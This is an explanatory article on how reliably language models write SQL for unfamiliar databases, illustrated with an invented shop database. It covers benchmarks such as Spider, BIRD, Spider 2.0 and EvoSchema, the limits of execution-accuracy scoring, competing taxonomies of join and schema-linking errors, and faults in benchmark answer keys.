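# Reliability of LLM-generated SQL on unfamiliar databases: schema-linking, join and aggregation errors

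## What does a language model have to get right to query a database it has never seen?

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a SQL query that answers it from a given database. SQL (Structured Query Language) is the standard language for retrieving data from databases such as those holding sales records, patient files or bank accounts. Most people who need answers from these databases cannot write SQL. Researchers have worked on automating this translation for decades, and large language models now do most of it.

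The model usually receives the question and the schema, which lists the database's tables, their columns, and the keys that connect them. It writes a query, which the database runs to return rows. When the database is new to the model, the schema may be the only information it has, and a schema gives the names of tables and columns but very little about what they mean.

### A small shop

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each table holds one kind of thing, each row is one instance of that thing, and each column records one fact about it. The examples below all use the database of an invented shop, which has five tables.

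| Table | Columns | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| customers | customer_id, name | 1 Ana; 2 Ben; 3 Cy |
| products | product_id, name, price | the goods on sale |
| orders | order_id, customer_id, order_date, total | no. 1, Ana, 3 March, 100; no. 2, Ana, 3 March, 50; no. 3, Cy, 4 March, 30 |
| order_lines | line_id, order_id, product_id | three for order 1; one for order 2; one for order 3 |
| payments | payment_id, order_id, amount | 60 and 40 for order 1; 50 for order 2; 30 for order 3 |

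Ben has no orders.

A primary key is a column whose value uniquely identifies a row, such as customer_id in customers. A foreign key is a column that points to a primary key elsewhere. The orders table stores Ana's number, 1, in its own customer_id column instead of her name. PostgreSQL's tutorial page *Foreign Keys* shows that this widely used open-source database system rejects a new row whose foreign key matches nothing, so nobody could enter an order for customer 9, who is not in customers.

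### The parts of a query

SELECT lists the columns to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE keeps only the rows that meet a condition:

```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE total > 40;
```

This returns orders 1 and 2.

A JOIN pairs rows from two tables according to a matching rule, usually foreign key to primary key. PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* distinguishes the inner join, which drops any row without a match, from the left join, which keeps every row of the first table and puts NULL, an empty value, where the second table has no match. An inner join of customers to orders gives three rows, two for Ana and one for Cy. A left join gives four because it also keeps Ben, who has no orders.

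An aggregate function computes one result from many rows. Over the whole orders table COUNT gives 3, SUM of the totals gives 180 and AVG gives 60. GROUP BY splits the rows first and computes one result per group, so grouping the orders by date gives 150 for 3 March and 30 for 4 March. WHERE does its filtering before any of this happens, and for that reason, as PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* explains, it cannot contain an aggregate. To find the largest order a query needs a subquery, a query inside another query, which works out the maximum separately:

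```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders
WHERE total = (SELECT MAX(total) FROM orders);
```

An alias is a short name for a table within a query, used to show which table a column belongs to. The customers and products tables both have a column called name, so a query that uses both tables has to specify which name column it uses, for example c.name or p.name.

### One question and the choices behind its answer

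Suppose the shop's owner asks: "What is the total value of each customer's orders?" A correct query is:

```sql
SELECT c.customer_id, c.name, SUM(o.total)
FROM customers AS c
LEFT JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name;
```

It returns 150 for Ana, NULL for Ben and 30 for Cy. Four lines of SQL, but whoever writes them has to settle quite a lot:

- Which columns. "Value" has to mean orders.total, although products.price and payments.amount are also sums of money. Matching the words of a question to tables, columns and stored values is known as schema linking.
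- Which join path, meaning the chain of tables and key matches that connects the data. Here it runs from customers to orders and stops. It has to be a left join, because "each customer" includes Ben.
- Which grain, meaning what one row stands for. The joined rows are one per order (plus Ben's), and the answer should be one per customer. Grouping by name alone would merge two customers who were both called Ana.
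- Which aggregate. The question calls for a sum, where "how many orders" would call for a count and "typical order" perhaps for an average.
- Which alias. Both tables have a customer_id. With o.customer_id in the first line, Ben's row would lose its number.

An analyst at the shop makes most of these choices without noticing because she knows what the tables are for, but the model has to infer them from names and keys.

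### Why a wrong query runs without complaint

The database checks a query before running it. PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage* describes two steps. A parser tests the text against the grammar of SQL, then a second process works out which tables, functions and operators the text refers to and attaches data types to the columns. The second step rejects a misspelled column name or an attempt to SUM the customers' names. The database never receives the owner's question, so it can't check the query against it. Each of the following alterations to the correct query passes every check.

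| Alteration | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct) | 150 | NULL | 30 |
| JOIN in place of LEFT JOIN | 150 | no row | 30 |
| AVG in place of SUM | 75 | NULL | 30 |
| A further left join to order_lines | 350 | NULL | 30 |
| Grouping by o.order_id as well | 100 and 50, in two rows | NULL | 30 |
| Matching o.order_id to c.customer_id | 100 | 50 | 30 |

The last row is the worst case. It credits Ben with an order that Ana placed, yet the three figures still add up to the shop's true total of 180. Both joined columns hold whole numbers, so the database raises no error. Foreign keys don't prevent the mistake either, because they restrict what data can be stored but not which columns a query can join on.

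*TAHOE* (2026), which describes a system that learns hints from past mistakes, divides failures into syntax errors and semantic errors. When a query has a syntax error, the database engine rejects it and returns a message that a program can act on. A query with a semantic error runs but returns the wrong data. The paper's example is a query that ends in LIMIT 1, and so returns a single row, when the user wanted ties included. Finding such an error requires either a known correct answer, which isn't available in ordinary use, or a person who checks.

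### What "never seen" can mean

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tuned on and the data it is used on. In text-to-SQL, the main difference is an unfamiliar schema, and a schema can be unfamiliar in several ways.

Before 2018, most datasets with complex queries each used a single database for both training and testing, often with several paraphrases of each question, so a model could do well by memorising query templates and picking one. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) prevents this by using different databases for training and testing. It has 10,181 questions on 200 databases in 138 subject areas, with a gold query (a human-written reference query) for each question. Students rewrote abbreviated column names such as "stu_id" as plain words, and left out vague questions and those that need outside knowledge.

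Real databases are bigger and messier. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, introduced BIRD, which has 12,751 question–query pairs on 95 databases totaling 33.4 gigabytes. Its stored values are often dirty (salaries kept as text with "US$" and commas in them), and many questions come with a note of outside knowledge, such as the fact that a basketball database codes "center" as "C". Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Spider 2.0*, introduced 632 tasks drawn from enterprise uses of cloud and local database systems, each with its own dialect of SQL. They count an average of 27 columns per database in the original Spider, 54 in BIRD and 744 in Spider 2.0. The benchmark's official site, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, now lists two sets of 547 text-to-SQL tasks and a separate set of 68 data-transformation tasks, so a "Spider 2.0 score" can refer to any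 of the three.

Unclear table and column names add a difficulty separate from the database's size. If the shop's orders.total were named ord.amt2, the correct query would have the same structure but be much harder to find. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) gives an example from a chemistry database, where a question about carcinogenic compounds depended on a table called molecule and a column called label, whose value was a plus or minus sign. The model got the question wrong, but got it right when the table was renamed Chem_Molecules and the column carcinogenic_flag.

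Descriptive names can also make a test too easy. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) points out that a model can guess names in Spider that it should have looked up, because the column names mirror their plain meanings and the model may have memorised public schemas during training. Spider's own training set excludes its test databases, but a language model may still have seen them elsewhere. As a control, the study copied 30 databases and replaced every table and column name with an opaque code such as t_8e107, leaving the data unchanged.

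A model also has to handle the same data arranged differently. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, generated ten schemas from one design for a social media site, all holding the same facts, and put the same questions to models on each. One schema might keep every kind of account in a single table with a "type" column, and another might give each kind its own table. A link between two things can be a column or a separate table, and a list of values can sit in one cell or spread over many rows. One question was about the views each creator's content had received. Where creators had their own table, the query returned 2,843 rows. In a schema that folded creators into the general accounts table but kept streamers (a subtype of creator) separate, the model joined through the streamers table and got 1,480 rows, losing nearly half the creators with no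 error message.

The last case is a schema that changes after a model has been tuned on it. *EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorts these changes into four types: new names, finer or coarser detail, changed relations between tables and columns, and changed complexity. It simulates them on BIRD's databases by adding, removing, renaming, splitting and merging columns and tables. The questions stay the same, and the gold query changes where necessary. For example, a question about patients with low albumin needs a join between a patient table and a laboratory table, but if the two tables are merged, the query must drop the join. Some variants remove a column or table that the answer depends on. The correct response is then that the schema is insufficient, so a model that always produces a query will fail on these variants.

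### How the benchmarks score an answer

All three benchmarks now rely mainly on running the query and looking at what comes back. The usual measure is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the gold query on the test database. Li and colleagues write it as

EX = (1/N) · Σ 1(Vₙ, V̂ₙ)

where N is the number of questions, Vₙ is the result of the gold query for question n, V̂ₙ is the result of the model's query, and the function 1(·) equals 1 if the two results are identical and 0 otherwise. This is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, because the same question often has several correct translations.

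Execution accuracy can count a query that answers the wrong question as correct. Suppose the model answers the shop owner's question by joining customers to orders to payments and summing payments.amount. The result is 150 for Ana, NULL for Ben and 30 for Cy, identical to the gold result. But the query calculates how much each customer has paid, which is not what the owner asked. The results match only because every order in this database is paid in full. If Cy had paid only 10 of the 30 so far, the query would return 10 for Cy, while the gold result would still be 30.

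*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) defines two queries as equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No program can decide this in general, and a match on one database is much weaker evidence. The paper's method makes small changes to each gold query, such as dropping a condition or turning "at least 34" into "more than 34", which gives about 94 near misses per query on Spider. It then generates random databases and keeps a small set on which the near misses return different results from the gold query. A single database failed to expose 5% of the near misses, while a thousand random ones exposed more than 99%.

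That 5% applies to artificial near misses, so it doesn't estimate how many model errors go undetected. Coincidental matches are probably rarer on large databases than on a shop database with three customers. Still, if the gold queries are right (and some are faulty), any coincidental match raises the score.

A strict comparison can also reject a correct answer because of its format, such as when a query returns the right customers plus one extra column. Lei and colleagues therefore wrote scoring scripts for Spider 2.0 that ignore columns the question did not require. Kanchinadam and colleagues told their models to return only identifiers, because otherwise too many results failed to match for reasons unrelated to the schema.

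## How much worse do models do on unfamiliar schemas?

Lei and colleagues released the Spider 2.0 benchmark in late 2024. They ran o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, inside an agent (a program that lets a model run queries, look at the results and try again), and it solved 21.3% of the tasks. Methods built on GPT-4 had already reached 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on BIRD.

Those three figures come from different systems, so they don't measure one model's drop. Lei and colleagues' website for the benchmark gives a fairer comparison, in which GPT-4o scored 86.6% on the original Spider and 10.1% on Spider 2.0. Some older methods failed completely. CodeS-15B, an open model fine-tuned to write SQL, scored 60.37% on BIRD's test set in October 2023, according to BIRD's website, but zero on Spider 2.0-Snow, a set of 547 text-to-SQL tasks that run on the Snowflake cloud database.

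### Scores since then

Scores have risen considerably since then. BIRD is the more reliable record of the increase because its organisers keep the test set private and run the submitted systems themselves.

| Date | System | Execution accuracy on BIRD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT | 39.30 |
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | 54.89 |
| July 2024 | Distillery with GPT-4o | 71.83 |
| June 2026 | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04 |
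| August 2026 | top of the leaderboard | 82 |
| for comparison | data engineers and database students | 92.96 |

The June 2026 figure is from BIRD's single-model track. According to Google Cloud, this track restricts the preprocessing, retrieval and agent frameworks that teams often use to raise their scores. Google Cloud's earlier entry scored 76.13%. Gemini-SQL2 is a Google system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. General-purpose models scored well below it, with GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Those scores are roughly equal to the best specialised system's score two years earlier.

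The newest figures, from August 2026, come from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s. Their own model, trained specifically for text-to-SQL, passed the human score of 92.96% when it wrote 16 queries per question and kept one from the largest group that returned the same result. However, they tested it on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, a benchmark whose answers experts have checked, while the human score comes from BIRD itself.

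On Spider 2.0-Snow the change is more dramatic. At the end of May 2026 the top listed score was 90.31%, from a system called Native mini, and the next two entries had 86.28% and 84.10%. (Earlier that month Kanchinadam and colleagues took a figure of 96.7% from the same website. The site covers several task sets and its maintainers revise scores, which may explain the difference.)

Better models account for only part of that rise. On the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 25.78% with the benchmark's basic agent, 38.39% with Chat2DB's agent and 61.43% with one from the delivery company Meituan. DeepSeek-R1 ranges from 10.55% to 63.80%. A score on this benchmark depends on both the model and its agent, and low scores in 2024 often reflected a crude agent.

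The 90% may also overstate how well agents do on unfamiliar schemas. On 24 December 2024 Lei and colleagues published the expected results for every task, though the gold SQL for only a few, so that teams could score themselves. A team can now run its agent on the 547 questions repeatedly, see which ones fail, and adjust the prompts and tools until they pass. Models trained since then may also have learned the answers. The site advises against fine-tuning on the released queries and doesn't rank runs that used the published list of tables each question needs. Neither rule excludes an agent whose developers have spent a year improving it on the same questions.

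By 2026 these schemas were effectively no longer unfamiliar, so 90.31% probably overstates the same system's accuracy on a company's private database. Nothing on the leaderboard suggests that anyone cheated, and tuning on public questions is normal practice. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, also reports an error rate of 62.8% in the set's annotations, so an answer that matches them can still be wrong.

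### What else changed along with the schema

The original Spider also tests models on databases outside its training set, so the fall from 91.2% to 21.3% must owe a lot to other differences between the benchmarks. Besides having far more columns per database, Spider 2.0 has much longer queries that use more functions:

| | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test databases | 40 | 15 | 213 |
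| Tokens (words and symbols) per gold query | 18.5 | 30.9 | 148.3 |
| Functions per gold query | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.1 |

Lei and colleagues selected for difficulty, keeping only databases with more than 200 columns or a nested structure and only queries longer than 50 tokens. About 86% of the queries use functions specific to one database system.

A query can fail because of its SQL dialect alone. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the ten best-paid employees. The tested system ended its query with LIMIT 10, which works in MySQL, but Oracle's database rejects it and needs FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY. The model had interpreted the question and the schema correctly, and this kind of failure at least produces an error message.

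The headline drop in accuracy combines the effects of long queries, unusual SQL dialects, huge schemas and unfamiliarity. To isolate the effect of an unfamiliar schema, an experiment has to keep the questions and the underlying facts the same and change only how the tables organize those facts.

### The same facts in ten schemas

Kanchinadam and colleagues published the purest version of this experiment in May 2026. Their ten social media schemas all came from one entity–relationship model. Designers draw up such a model before deciding on tables, to describe the things a business keeps records of and how they relate. The researchers asked a model the same 15 questions on each schema, then repeated the test for a retail business. The model had one attempt at each question, and the prompt contained the table definitions and the question but no rows of data.

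They had no gold queries. Instead they took every pair of schemas (ten schemas make 45 pairs) and counted the questions on which the model's two queries returned the same result. The average agreement was:

| Model family | Social media (%) | Retail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek | 33.9 | 47.4 |

The social media runs used Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5 and a DeepSeek model. The retail runs used clearer questions and some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it's impossible to tell which change raised the scores.

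The agreement rate sets an upper limit on accuracy. Correct answers to one question match each other, so a model that is right on c of the ten schemas must agree on at least c(c − 1)/2 of the 45 pairs. ChatGPT 5 agreed on 43.6% of the pairs, or about 19.6 per question, so it was right on at most 6.8 of the ten schemas on average. The same calculation gives a maximum of 6.0 for DeepSeek, 8.3 for Claude and 9.1 for Gemini on the social media questions. True accuracy could be much lower, because a model can give the same wrong answer on all ten schemas.

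They could also be somewhat higher, because the ceiling assumes that each question has exactly one correct result. Several of the social media questions ask for a "top 50" without specifying how to break ties, so two correct queries can return different lists. One of the questions with the most disagreement asks for the top 50 creators with content that has three or more tags, without specifying how to rank them. Most of the retail questions specify the order of the results.

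The study also lacks a baseline for random variation, because no model answered the same question twice on the same schema. Any difference between attempts therefore counts as an effect of the schema. One of the reported mismatches looks like random variation. The question was which subscribers follow a creator who owns more than one channel, and the tables it needed had the same structure in both schemas. DeepSeek answered correctly on one schema, but on the other it grouped only by subscriber and so included people who follow two creators with one channel each.

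Still, many of the mismatches clearly do come from the schema:

- In one schema, live streams shared a table with other live content, which had no host recorded. Asked who had hosted the most live streams, Gemini returned NULL, with 2,000 streams to its name.
- On the same schema Claude had to count the clips taken from each live stream. It left out the condition that would have kept only live streams, and returned about 2,000 extra rows.
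- Another schema recorded the link between clips and streams in a separate table, which by its nature lists only streams that have clips. Claude counted from that table, so the streams with no clips vanished from the answer.

Each model's answers mostly agreed with one another on simple counts across a single relationship, such as subscribers per creator. They diverged when a question involved several relationships or a condition such as "at least one derived clip". Schemas with a separate table for each kind of thing generally gave more agreement than schemas that merged several kinds into one. ChatGPT 5 was an exception. One of its two worst schemas used separate tables throughout, and it did relatively well on some of the merged designs. Fifteen questions per domain are too few to rank the ten designs finely.

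For the retail business, the researchers then added the missing context to the prompt: the entities and their attributes, how the entities relate, and the choices behind each schema, such as storing several types of product in one table. Averaged over the four models, the share of comparisons in which a model's own answers conflicted fell from about 28% to about 10%. This suggests that missing information, rather than an inability to write the query, caused much of the inconsistency. The researchers note that real databases rarely come with such a description.

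The remaining 10% included one question that every model had trouble with, about which clothing items pair with the most accessories. For one swimwear product, the query on one schema returned five accessories and the query on another returned four. The data was the same in both, so at least one count was wrong.

### Altering a schema the model was trained for

The EvoSchema benchmark, posted in March 2026, tests more ordinary schema changes, the kind made when someone reorganises a database. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models (Code Llama, Mistral, Llama 3 and SQLCoder, each with seven or eight billion parameters) on BIRD's training questions, then tested them on its evaluation questions with both the original and altered schemas. They ran the same tests on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fine-tuning. The table gives execution accuracy in percent.

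| Change | Questions | Code Llama | Mistral | Llama 3 | SQLCoder | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,068 | 58 | 59 | 55 | 58 | 44 | 47 |
| Add columns | 846 | 57 | 56 | 52 | 55 | 43 | 46 |
| Remove unneeded columns | 1,076 | 59 | 60 | 56 | 60 | 45 | 47 |
| Rename columns | 947 | 54 | 55 | 49 | 56 | 43 | 45 |
| Split columns | 37 | 41 | 35 | 38 | 43 | 41 | 46 |
| Merge columns | 44 | 70 | 70 | 73 | 66 | 61 | 68 |
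| Add tables | 1,014 | 40 | 39 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
| Rename tables | 1,063 | 56 | 55 | 52 | 56 | 43 | 47 |
| Split tables | 824 | 38 | 36 | 40 | 43 | 40 | 47 |
| Merge tables | 569 | 43 | 45 | 42 | 47 | 37 | 45 |

Changes to whole tables hurt the fine-tuned models most. Adding irrelevant tables lowered their scores by 18 to 20 points, splitting tables by 15 to 23, and merging tables by 11 to 15. Renaming lowered scores by 2 to 6 points, but the new names were sensible and kept the old meaning (SEX became Gender). Opaque names such as t_8e107 would probably do more harm.

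Adding tables hurt the models because they had learned to join whatever tables they were shown. In training and in the intact condition, the prompt contained only the tables that the question needed, so when one to three unrelated tables from the same database appeared, the models joined those too. Zhang and colleagues scored each query's choice of tables out of 100, penalising both wrong and missing tables. With the extra tables, Code Llama fell from 89.8 to 57.9, and GPT-4 only from 89.0 to 85.8. Training with irrelevant tables in the prompt removed nearly all of this particular drop.

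In a variant of the experiment, the researchers drew the training and test questions from the same databases. This made little difference, as adding extra tables to the prompt still lowered the table score from 87.2 to 61.1. A schema can therefore be unfamiliar to a model because the prompt presents it differently, even if the model was trained on that database.

To measure execution accuracy, the researchers had to rebuild the altered databases with invented values, and they dropped the questions whose gold query would no longer run. The rows of the table therefore cover different questions, and a row can be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the alteration. This must be why merging columns seems to help every model, GPT-4 by 21 points. The rows on splitting and merging columns also cover only 37 and 44 questions.

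GPT-4's execution accuracy appears almost unaffected, staying between 45% and 48% in every condition except merged columns, but a model that starts at 47% has fewer correct answers to lose. People also judged samples of up to 200 answers per condition, because execution accuracy sometimes counts a wrong query as correct. They rated 62% of GPT-4's answers correct on intact schemas, 57% with split tables, 56% with added tables and 55% with merged tables. Two samples of 200 can differ by that much through chance, so GPT-4 may have lost a few points or none.

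When a variant lacked a column or table needed for the answer, a version of Code Llama trained on such cases declined about 84% of the time and wrote a query anyway the rest of the time. It also became more likely to refuse ordinary questions, declining nearly 8% of those it could have answered.

Neither study tested the frontier models of late 2026. EvoSchema used models from 2023 and 2024, and Kanchinadam and colleagues used models that were current in spring 2026. Zhu and colleagues report scores for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, but only on ordinary benchmark questions with unmodified schemas. Larger models held up better than small fine-tuned ones in EvoSchema, so today's best models probably lose less than the tables above imply, though nobody has measured how much less.

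### What it is worth to know the database

Another way to measure the effect of unfamiliarity is to keep the schema the same and give the model what an experienced user would know. BIRD allows a rough comparison, since many of its questions come with a note of outside knowledge and some teams submitted the same system with and without the notes. On BIRD's 2024 leaderboard, an IBM system scored 67.86% with the notes and 57.13% without them. ChatGPT's score in March 2023 fell from 39.30% to 26.77% without them. The notes added about 11 points to the first score and 13 to the second, although the two systems differed greatly in ability. Someone has to write such notes, and they fit each question more closely than a company's documentation would.

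Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues (2026), in *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge*, tried to obtain the knowledge automatically. Their system, Tk-Boost, has an agent answer a few questions on a database, then analyses the agent's mistakes to find what it misunderstood, such as a column's purpose. It stores each correction with the conditions under which it applies, and retrieves the relevant ones when the agent writes later queries. This raised the accuracy of existing agents by up to 16.9% on Spider 2.0 and 13.7% on BIRD. Those are the best results among several agents, all tested on databases where they had practised. An agent connected to a company's database for the first time would have none of these corrections.

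## Which errors recur, and how far can the counts be trusted?

An accuracy score gives the number of failed queries, but someone has to read them to find out what went wrong and sort the errors into types. At least five research groups have done this since 2023, and their rankings of the most common errors differ a lot. They tested different models on different databases and sorted the errors by different rules. Many of the "failures" were also correct queries that were marked wrong because the gold query was faulty.

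### Five attempts to sort the failures

Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *DIN-SQL*, ran Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 500 questions from Spider's training databases. They read every query whose result differed from the gold result and sorted these queries into six groups. The largest group was schema-linking errors. For example, when asked for the average and maximum capacity of all stadiums, the model returned a column named "average" instead of averaging the capacities. The second largest was join errors, in which the model left out a table or joined on the wrong foreign keys. The smaller groups were GROUP BY mistakes, errors in nested queries and set operations, invalid SQL, and other errors.

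Lei and colleagues found a different order of error types on Spider 2.0. In a sample of 300 examples, 35.5% of the errors were in data analysis. About half of those came from planning a chain of nested queries, and the rest from functions specific to one database system and from advanced calculations. Schema linking accounted for 27.6% and joins for 8.3%. Databases in BigQuery, Google's cloud system, often declare no foreign keys, so a model has to infer matching columns from their names.

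Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 999 wrong queries for *NL2SQL-BUGs*. Three systems had written them for questions in BIRD's development set, which is public and which teams use for testing. The researchers first checked the gold queries and discarded the faulty ones. Two doctoral students then independently labelled each wrong query using 31 error types. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

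The largest count is by Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*. They ran four published systems built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o on Spider and BIRD, and spent about 840 person-hours on the 4,602 queries that failed. Each label they assigned describes an edit that would help repair the query. They called a query unclassifiable if it could only be fixed by a rewrite.

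*PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify each failure of six models on BIRD by cause: misreading the database, misreading the question, or writing the wrong SQL despite understanding both.

| Count | Wrong queries | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pourreza and Rafiei | Codex's failures on 500 Spider questions | schema linking, then joins |
| Lei and colleagues | agents' errors on 300 Spider 2.0 examples | data analysis 35.5%, schema linking 27.6%, joins 8.3% |
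| Liu and colleagues | 999 from three systems on BIRD | wrong columns and wrong tables, then filter conditions and stored values |
| Shen and colleagues | 4,602 from four systems on BIRD and Spider | unclassifiable 40%, wrong output column or calculation 12%, impossible value 9%, wrong tables 8% |
| Tian and Zhang | failures of six models on BIRD | database misread 41.3%, SQL wrongly written 33.9%, question misread 24.8% |

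The percentages for Shen and colleagues are shares of 3,655 labels, after they had set aside the failures they blamed on the benchmark.

The counts consistently show that most wrong queries still run. Liu and colleagues found that only 9 of the CodeS model's 667 failures on BIRD and 2 of its 170 on Spider were syntax errors. In Shen and colleagues' data for one system on BIRD, errors that stop a query from running made up 12% of the labels with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4o.

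### Why the rankings differ

In the invented shop, the model answers "What is the total value of each customer's orders?" by joining in the payments table and summing payments.amount. Its only mistake is reading "value" as money received. Pourreza and Rafiei would probably record one schema-linking failure. Liu and colleagues' scheme gives the same query two labels, one for a wrong column and one for an unneeded table. GPT-4o, which sorted errors for Tian and Zhang, would have to classify the mistake as a misreading of either the question or the database, and either choice would be reasonable.

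One error can also cause others. A model that picks the wrong table then has to take columns from it and join it to something, so a single mistake can show up as three. All three are counted if the labeling scheme allows several labels per query, but only one is recorded if it allows a single label.

Liu and colleagues tested how well six models could recognise each error type, and the number of errors of each type can be estimated from the published rates. For example, the rates of 36.13%, 36.97% and 37.82% for unneeded tables fit 43, 44 and 45 out of 119. By this method, the 999 queries have nearly 1,900 error labels, or about two each. These include roughly 360 wrong columns, 238 wrong values, 119 unneeded tables, 118 missing filter conditions, 96 wrong tables and 79 wrong join conditions.

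The papers also define their error categories differently. Liu and colleagues call a wrong filter a "condition" error only if at least two of its three parts (column, operator, value) are wrong, and a "value" error if only the value is wrong. Pourreza and Rafiei count missed column names, table names and entities mentioned in the question as schema-linking errors, so they would have put some of Liu and colleagues' value errors in that category. Shen and colleagues' "wrong output column or calculation" includes ratios with the wrong numerator or denominator, which Lei and colleagues would more likely call data analysis errors.

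None of the five schemes has a heading for fan-out, the repetition of rows when one row of a table matches several rows of another. In the shop example, a needless join to order_lines wrongly raised Ana's total from 150 to 350. A person sorting failures could call that an unneeded table, a bad join or a bad aggregation, so these tables don't show how often fan-out happens.

Then there is the model. Shen and colleagues ran one system, MAC-SQL, on BIRD with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the mixture of errors changed along with the total:

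| Label | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output column or calculation | 115 | 84 |
| Wrong choice of tables | 87 | 10 |
| Column attributed to a table that lacks it | 70 | 13 |
| Wrong filter condition | 64 | 42 |
| Value that the column cannot hold | 59 | 26 |
| "Equals" where a list needs IN | 15 | 22 |
| Unclassifiable | 274 | 195 |
| All labels | 786 | 448 |

The better model almost stopped choosing the wrong tables, but its wrong outputs fell by only about a quarter. A 2023 ranking of Codex's errors could therefore be accurate for Codex but misleading for its successors. Nobody has published a comparable hand count for the frontier models of late 2026.

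Join-error counts can also reflect bugs in the software around the model. Another of the four systems, CHESS, produced 58 queries on BIRD that joined or compared unrelated columns, against 27 and 6 for two other systems that also used GPT-3.5. A bug in CHESS was removing foreign-key columns from the prompt, so the model lacked the information it needed to join the tables. Shen and colleagues reported the bug, and the developers fixed it.

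Tian and Zhang's percentages need the most caution. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and found 88 correct. With 12% of the checked labels wrong, the true gap between misread databases and badly written SQL could be smaller or larger than seven points. GPT-4o was also one of the six models whose failures it labeled. Four of the other five have 20 billion parameters or fewer, so the percentages may overrepresent the mistakes of small models.

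### Computation or schema linking?

Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, avoids labels altogether. GPT-4o-mini answered 800 BIRD questions on eight databases, with the schema and BIRD's notes of outside knowledge in the prompt. It wrote eight queries per question, and Richardson scored the one it wrote most often. Overall accuracy was 45.1%. Richardson then grouped the questions by what the gold query contained:

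| Gold query contains | Questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as ratios and percentages | 137 | 27.7 |
| A nested subquery | 50 | 28.0 |
| CASE (an if-then rule) | 63 | 28.6 |
| GROUP BY | 69 | 29.0 |
| DISTINCT (removal of duplicates) | 123 | 31.7 |
| ORDER BY | 163 | 33.1 |
| At least one join | 636 | 44.1 |
| An aggregate function | 350 | 45.1 |

Accuracy varied little with the number of joins in the gold query: it was 48% with none, 45% with one, 41% with two and 45% with three or more. Richardson concludes that the errors lie in computation rather than schema linking, and that the model often finds the right tables and columns but then gets the ratio, grouping or ranking wrong.

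The sharp drop in GPT-4o's wrong-table errors and the large data-analysis group on Spider 2.0 also fit this pattern. *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes DSR-SQL, a system that first selects the relevant part of a schema. On Spider 2.0-Snow, this step kept 91% of what the questions needed (its recall), compared with 63% for an earlier system's matching step. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the SQL, DSR-SQL still answered only 35.28% of the questions correctly. Missing tables are unlikely to explain most of the failures, although a model can have the right table and still use the wrong column.

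Still, Richardson's table shows only which questions are hard, because Richardson did not sort the failures by cause. A query that needed a GROUP BY may have failed because the model filtered on the wrong column.

Richardson splits the questions into 225 "logic-heavy" ones, whose gold queries contain arithmetic, a subquery, CASE or GROUP BY, and 575 simpler ones. Accuracy was 29.3% on the logic-heavy questions and 51.3% on the simpler ones, which works out to about 159 and 280 failures. Logic-heavy questions were more likely to fail, but nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers came from the simpler questions.

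Another limit of the flat line for joins is that Richardson counted the joins in the gold query, so the line could stay flat even if over-joining (adding tables that the question doesn't need) were common. When a model adds two unneeded tables to a one-table question and fails, the failure lowers the accuracy for questions with no joins. The result is good evidence that long join paths were not especially hard for GPT-4o-mini on BIRD's fairly small databases. It is weak evidence about cloud databases with hundreds of columns and no declared keys.

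The GROUP BY figure also rests on 69 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 40%. Grouping is clearly harder than average here, but the sample is too small to rank it against arithmetic or subqueries. Richardson, like nearly everyone, used BIRD's gold queries as published.

### Faults in the answer key

Jin and colleagues, who found a 62.8% error rate in Spider 2.0-Snow, also audited BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection of 500 development questions. Of the 498 left after removing duplicates, 263 (52.8%) had a fault in the question, the note of outside knowledge or the gold query.

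The four researchers used an agent built on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to run test queries against the database and write a report on each suspicious example. Two of the researchers checked each report separately, and all four discussed any disagreements. They then searched the same databases for repeats of the faults they had found, and added 161 faults that experts from a team called Arcwise had already reported. For Spider 2.0-Snow, they could audit only the 121 of 547 questions whose gold queries are public.

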